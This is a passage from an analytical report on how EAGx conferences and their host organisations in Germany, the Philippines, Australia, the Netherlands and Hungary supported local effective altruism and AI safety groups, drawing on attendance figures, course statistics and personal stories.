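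Some of the benefits go to people and organisations other than the host. Moneer Moukaddem came to Berlin in 2024 looking for a high-impact job and met a career adviser there. A year later he returned as an adviser for a different organisation, Successif. This was good for the movement, but EA Germany gained no staff member or volunteer from it. Neighbouring communities also use the conference. EA Switzerland's *EAGx Berlin 2026* invites Swiss members to travel there as a group.

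Niels Doehring organised EAGxBerlin 2025 and became director of EA Germany in 2026. In an invitation to a meeting in Berlin, Doehring and Milli say his plans include more in-person events in the city. Organising a conference for over 500 people is good preparation for running a national group, and it gives the group time to assess a possible director. Of the benefits hosts hope for, training organisers has the clearest example here, although one appointment isn't enough to tell how often it happens.

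#### A student group that closed

A student group in Berlin decided to wind down after two years, despite the city's long run of EAGx conferences. Its meetings usually drew three to six people, including two or three organisers. Newcomers saw a nearly empty room and rarely came back. The organisers tried three campuses, different days, a book club, posters and flyers, and none of it made much difference. Their introductory programme did better, but many of its participants weren't students.

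They blamed the lack of a core group and Berlin itself, where students live far apart and may need an hour to reach an evening meeting. They had also asked other community builders for advice at EAGx events, but the advice rarely suited their city. EA Germany's retreats for organisers motivated them more, though much of the advice there also assumed a compact campus. EA Germany has since stopped these retreats.

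In Eindhoven, Irene H and Jelle had recruited members through a course before they took them to Rotterdam, whereas the Berlin organisers had hardly anyone to take. The Berlin group's experience shows that having a conference in the same city isn't enough to help a struggling group. It doesn't prove that a conference can't help, because bringing members to EAGxBerlin isn't among the many things the organisers report trying. A conference probably helps most when a group already has a dozen people who like meeting each other.

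### The Philippines

Manila hosted EAGxPhilippines on 20–22 October 2023. According to the event page, *EAGxPhilippines 2023*, the organisers wanted to attract both newcomers and EA professionals, mainly from Southeast and East Asia. A conference at home mattered more in the Philippines than in Europe. In an April 2023 review of its situation, EA Philippines listed the difficulty of getting visas for EA hubs abroad as a threat to its members' careers, because it kept them from making useful contacts.

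Local interest exceeded expectations. The group hoped that 70 Filipinos would sign up by the end of September, and the conference had approved 120 by the 23rd. This comparison slightly overstates the result, because the target referred to a list of 100 priority people, while the 120 seem to include any Filipino the organisers had accepted. The 120 figure also counts approvals rather than attendance. Still, it is large for a community in which 297 people had ever completed an introductory course.

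EA Philippines planned to build on this interest after the conference, but by then it had lost its main grant and was looking for new leaders. It was therefore least able to invite attendees to courses and meetings in the months when it should have been doing so. It's impossible to say how many of the 120 drifted away as a result.

The Philippine community survived. Between April 2024 and March 2025, EA Philippines held ten community events with an average of 13 people. More than 69 Filipinos went to EAGxSingapore in 2024, and 14 of them volunteered there, two as team leads. The Manila conference may have given some of them the confidence to travel and help run another one. But many might have gone anyway, because Singapore is much easier to reach than London or San Francisco.

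A new group started in Davao, far south of Manila, and its founder recruited five co-organisers. This was progress for a community that had named its concentration in the capital as a weakness. EA Philippines mentions its own support and CEA's organiser training programme in connection with the group, but not the 2023 conference.

The next large event at home was supposed to be a one-day Summit. The event page (*EA Summit*) and EA Philippines' *June 2025 Newsletter* (2025) listed it for 27 September 2025 at a conference centre in Makati, Metro Manila. By November, EA Global was listing it for 31 January 2026. Neither EA Philippines nor CEA appears to have published a report on the Summit, so it is unclear whether it took place then. If it did, it came more than two years after EAGxPhilippines.

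### Australia

Australia, by contrast, holds a conference every year, and its community is small and spread over long distances. For many members, an EAGx may be the only time each year they meet people from other cities in person. The organisers therefore spend a lot on attendees' travel, which Hutton lists among the largest expenses, alongside the venue and the organisers' time. For 2026, the maximum travel grant is higher for people travelling farther within Australia and New Zealand.

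The 2025 programme reflected this purpose. The team assumed that fewer than half the attendees would be in a session at any given time, so it ran fewer talks and left more time for meetings. It also dropped the Friday public keynote, which had attracted few outsiders, and held a fair instead. Organisations looking for staff, volunteers or collaborators each had 30 to 45 seconds to introduce themselves before people walked round the stalls. The organisers thought this worked much better. Their experience suggests that a public talk attached to an EAGx is a poor way to find newcomers, at least in a region where few people have heard of the movement.

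A yearly conference also gives the national group resources it can reuse. EA Australia can borrow the conference's laptops for its other events, and the two split the cost of a day of professional photography, with the conference paying A$800. The conference hired a designer who had already done good work for another EA Australia event. These gains are modest, and a group that hosts once, as the Philippines group did, has less chance to accumulate them.

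Regular hosting hasn't produced steady growth. Attendance fell in 2024 and 2025, even though total EAGx attendance rose in 2025. Hutton asks how to make the conference valuable for people who come every year, and whether the organisers should try. They have good reason to, because newcomers need experienced people to talk to, and in a community this small, many of those people will have been to several conferences already. They may stop coming if they no longer learn anything new.

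For the series' tenth anniversary, the organisers invited more than 300 people to Melbourne on 27–29 November, according to the event page, *EAGxAustralasia 2026*. That would be at least 24% more than in 2025. The EAGxBerlin team was aiming for more than 600 at its event two weeks earlier. By early December, neither team appeared to have published its attendance or feedback.

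## What the conferences and their hosts did for local AI safety groups

AI safety groups run courses, meetings or research on preventing harm from advanced AI. Many began as offshoots of effective altruism groups and still share members with them. An EAGx can introduce these members to researchers, employers and possible recruits. During the rest of the year, the host can also run courses and retreats, provide desks, or handle payroll and bank accounts for the safety groups. Public reports contain much more evidence of this year-round help than of help from the conferences.

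### AI at the conferences

About a fifth of the sessions at EAGxAmsterdam in December 2025 were about AI. EA Netherlands' *The Lineup for EAGxAmsterdam 2025 is Here! Apply by December 8th* lists 31 different talks and workshops, including six on AI:

- when AI might match human abilities;
- how to reach international agreement on "red lines" for AI;
- the state of AI governance and policy;
- careers in EU AI policy;
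- how to run an AI safety initiative;
- how to use AI to forecast global catastrophes.

The forecasting session is a borderline case because it treated AI mainly as a tool. There was also an AI safety meetup. For comparison, animal welfare had four sessions and global health three.

None of the six was about technical research, so a programmer curious about that work had to find a researcher to ask. This may not have mattered much, since attendees say they get the most from one-to-one meetings.

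The workshop on running an AI safety initiative was the most directly useful session for local groups. Alexander Müller of AISIG, a group in Groningen, and Andres Jimenez Nanhekhan of the Dutch Network for AI Safety led it. Herbert and mariekedev don't mention any group that started as a result in their annual review, but they published the review only three months after the workshop.

Hutton lists the six sessions that attendees in Australasia praised most often in the 2025 feedback survey. None has AI in its title, and they include a workshop on mental health and a talk on aid to the Pacific. This is weak evidence about the whole programme, because a list of favourites leaves out most of the sessions. The event pages *EAGxBerlin 2025* and *EAGxPhilippines 2023* don't list sessions, so they can't be used to count the AI sessions in Berlin or Manila.

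#### A change of plan in Berlin

In its 2024 report, EA Germany quotes an EAGxBerlin attendee who had planned to stay in software development and had found technical AI safety research interesting but "very daunting". At the conference, the attendee became convinced it was worth trying, got advice from people in the field, and decided to start right afterwards.

The quotation shows how a conference can change someone's plans, but not how often this happens. EA Germany chose it from the feedback on an event with about 500 attendees, and it describes what someone intended to do, not a job they had taken. Another attendee in the same report concluded almost the opposite, that a career outside high-impact charities wasn't the wrong path after all. EA Germany could learn much more by asking attendees like these a year later what they had done.

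#### The Melbourne unconferences

The best-documented link between an EAGx and a local AI safety community is in Melbourne, where organisers have twice planned an AI safety "unconference" around the main event. At an unconference, attendees propose the sessions and vote on them. The earlier one was free and probably took place in 2023. Its announcement, *AI Safety Unconference*, describes it as "sparked by the return of EAGx Australia to Melbourne".

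In *AI Safety Unconference, Melbourne 2025*, Kerrison (2025) announced a more selective event for about 50 people who already worked in AI safety or were moving into it. He scheduled it in the same building as EAGxAustralasia on the conference's opening day, to end half an hour before the conference began. If every place was filled and everyone stayed for the conference, they made up about a fifth of its 242 attendees.

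This arrangement suits a country where specialists live far apart, because EAGx gives them a reason to travel and a separate team can then run the specialist meeting at little cost to the host. The 2025 unconference had its own fiscal sponsor, Good Ancestors Policy, to handle its money. Kerrison also co-hosts New Zealand's first AI safety conference, which AI Safety Australia & New Zealand's *AI Safety New Zealand Conference 2026* advertises to researchers and policy specialists.

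### The Netherlands between conferences

Dutch student groups began producing AI safety groups in 2022. *Updates from the Dutch EA community* counts three that year, up from none in 2021, and describes groups in Delft, Eindhoven and Utrecht. The Utrecht group had 22 participants and ran two rounds of an AI safety course. One of its alumni later launched the European Network for AI Safety.

The student groups behind them also sent members to EAGxRotterdam, including 20 from Delft. But the conference was in November, so most of the new groups had probably already started. According to the update, EA Netherlands helped establish over a dozen EA groups, and its activities included a retreat for people interested in AI safety.

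The host's work between conferences also seems to have contributed to more recent organisations. Herbert and mariekedev report that Aithos, an AI safety research organisation, grew out of EA Netherlands' 2024 retreat. They also count the Dutch Network for AI Safety among the organisations that emerged from the community, though they don't explain how it began.

Three of the six personal stories in their review are about AI safety:

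- A marketing professional attended a rationality workshop and then took the introductory course. Within months, she had co-founded the revival of Amsterdam's AI safety group, which now runs technical and governance courses.
- A mathematics graduate found an internship through a WhatsApp group connected to the EA Netherlands network, and later a full-time job as an AI safety researcher. He said he probably wouldn't have changed direction without the shared office and the community.
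- A computer science graduate volunteered for an AI safety group that EA Netherlands had helped to start. At the national AI safety retreat, she heard a talk about a career in EU AI governance. She then won a place on a policy fellowship, which led to a research job.

None of the three mentions EAGx. The independent study of the group also found "strong movement into AI safety" among the people who changed careers. Herbert and mariekedev argue that people usually change direction after many contacts with a community. If so, a conference could have contributed without anyone thinking to mention it. Still, someone who works in the office every week has better reason to credit the office than a conference held every 18 months.

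EA Netherlands was less successful at using AI safety to attract newcomers. Its three AI safety co-working days had 44 attendances, and only 9% of the attendees, or about four people, were new to EA. The group had wanted at least 25% at events of this kind. It concluded that the days mainly helped people already in Dutch AI safety to coordinate, which is useful in a small field where people may not know who else is working on their problem.

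### Germany's administrative help

In 2024, EA Germany considered several projects on AI safety and other catastrophic risks: outreach to professionals, a website and newsletter, an introductory AI safety course, and events devoted to a single cause. It started none of them because it did not find "a good fit". The group was also short of staff that year, which probably made starting new projects harder.

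Another organisation, AIS Collab Germany, had already run such a course in winter 2023 and ran it again in summer 2024, so a second national course would probably have competed for the same people. About half of AIS Collab's participants stayed engaged throughout, and about a quarter said they planned a long-term career in AI safety, though some of them may have had that plan before they enrolled.

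EA Germany helped AI safety projects with their administration. It held grant money for nine groups and projects that lacked a suitable legal organisation of their own, including ML4Good Germany, which runs an AI safety course. It also formally employed 12 people whose salaries came from international funders, including Max Räuker, who was working to build up the field of AI governance. An organiser from EA Ulm, which used the grant service, said it left the group more time for events.

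Specialist organisations now do much of what EA Germany considered doing, so its decision to leave this work to others looks reasonable in hindsight. AI Safety Berlin's *AI Safety Lunch, Coworking & Talk with Ben from ControlAI* describes a network of people in research, policy and community building. The network rents desks that others in the field can use. It also organised a forum with BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, and invited members of EA Berlin. Safe AI Germany offered a mentored training programme, *Incubator (Spring 2026)*, for people who want to contribute to the field.

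### The Philippines before and after EAGx

AI safety activity in the Philippines began before Manila hosted an EAGx in October 2023. *EA Philippines' Progress in 2022* (Cuevas, BrianTan and colleagues, 2023) describes two students who started weekly discussions of a machine learning safety course in July 2022. In April 2023, EA Philippines and a developers' organisation held talks and a panel on AI ethics and safety, according to EA Philippines' *April 2023 Newsletter* (2023).

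WhiteBox Research started in Manila that August, two months before the conference. Its fellowship taught interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally. Brian Tan, one of its founders, had also co-founded EA Philippines. In a 2024 funding request, WhiteBox Research said it chose Manila partly for its active EA community, along with low living costs, widespread English and easy visas. In an earlier request on Manifund, *1.9 FTE for 9 months to pilot a training program in Manila*, it expected someone from EA Philippines or a student chapter to help with event logistics.

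The first fellowship received 53 applications and accepted 13 people, 10 of whom went on to do three months of guided research. The fellows' average age at the start was 21. Apart Research, which runs AI safety hackathons, invited five of them to do further research with it.

EAGxPhilippines could have helped WhiteBox find these fellows, because the training began four months after the conference. But WhiteBox doesn't mention the conference in its 2024 request. EA Philippines' November 2023 newsletter describes members' one-to-ones and new contacts at the conference, but doesn't mention any new AI safety project or job. The group's core team left at the end of that month.

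A newer group, AI Safety Diliman, has clearer ties to WhiteBox than to EAGx. Its president, Lexley Villasis, won a hackathon in May 2024 with WhiteBox's Kyle Reynoso and one of its fellows. Villasis and Reynoso later spoke together at an *Intro to AI Safety Talk*. According to Manila Bulletin's *Philippine researchers push for contextual AI governance* (2026), AI Safety Diliman planned to present the first projects from its AI governance programme in Quezon City that May.

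No published account appears to link EAGxPhilippines to WhiteBox or AI Safety Diliman. The documented connections are between people, several of whom knew each other through EA Philippines or WhiteBox.

### Hungary, which has not hosted

Hungary does not appear to have hosted an EAGx, yet it has a larger AI safety programme than many places that have. Its two groups share staff and many members, and they published a joint report, EA Hungary and AI Safety Hungary's *Growing together*. Each group ran four rounds of its introductory course between autumn 2023 and the end of 2024. AI Safety Hungary attracted more people at every stage:

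| | EA Hungary | AI Safety Hungary |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 234 | 378 |
| Reached the fourth session | 68 | 113 |
| Completed the course | 33 | 69 |
| Paid staff time, late 2024 | about 45 hours a week | about 86 hours a week |

Paid staff and advertising made this possible. The groups began with advertising budgets of under $250 per campaign, and their staff became good enough at advertising to launch an agency, Amplify, in September 2024. EA Netherlands hired Amplify the following year to advertise its introductory course.

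The Hungarian groups also sent people to conferences in other countries. Eighteen went to EAGxBerlin in 2024, and the groups estimate that 16 of them would not have gone without the groups. Across four in-person EAGx conferences in 2023 and 2024, they estimate the same for about 29 of 39 attendances. For EA Global in London, the figure was only about 3 of 12, probably because people who apply to EA Global are already more committed.

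These are the staff's own estimates, and the report doesn't describe what the attendees did next. But the estimates suggest that an AI safety group can get much of the benefit of an EAGx by encouraging its members to travel to one. This is far cheaper than hosting one, though it works much better in Budapest than in Manila, where the nearest conference is a flight away.

### Is EAGx the only place to discuss existential risk?

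In its July 2023 call for hosts, CEA gave another reason to hold EAGx conferences in new regions. It suspected that in many parts of the world, such as India, Latin America and East Asia, the conferences were among the few large events where people seriously considered existential risks (risks to humanity's survival or long-term future).

The claim still seems partly true of the Philippines, where people now discuss AI risks outside EA events, but not yet at anything clearly comparable to an EAGx. In October 2024, the nonprofit AI Safety Asia planned an online discussion of whether AI safety should focus on existential risks or on a wider range. DOST-ASTI's *AI Safety Asia and DOST presents virtual roundtable* (2024) shows that a government science agency and WhiteBox both supported it. But it was only 90 minutes long, and the projects at AI Safety Diliman's event deal with public debate,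 labour, law and governance. The country hasn't hosted an EAGx since 2023, so Filipinos who want to attend one have to go abroad.

Smaller EA events can help local groups in some of the same ways. AI Safety Turkey's *Effective Altruism Summit* describes a session the group organised at the 2025 EA Summit in Istanbul, where its co-founder spoke about the risks of AI and the need for more people in the field.

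Australia shows how quickly the situation can change, though it was not among CEA's examples. The University of Sydney hosts a two-day forum for researchers, government, industry and civil society, according to the Australian Government's *AI Safety Forum 2026*, and the country is setting up an AI Safety Institute. The forum has some connection to effective altruism, since Gradient Institute's *Inaugural AI Safety Forum* lists Open Philanthropy among the supporters of the first one, in 2024. Even so, Australians no longer depend on EAGx for a serious discussion of AI risk, though they may still need it for other existential risks. The EAGx programme in Amsterdam, for example, also had sessions on nuclear weapons and preventing pandemics.

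The claim is harder to judge for India and Latin America. EA Global listed an EAGx in India and Summits in Santiago and Buenos Aires for the second half of 2026. These listings show continuing interest in EA events there, but they don't show whether universities, governments or other groups hold large events of their own on the same risks.
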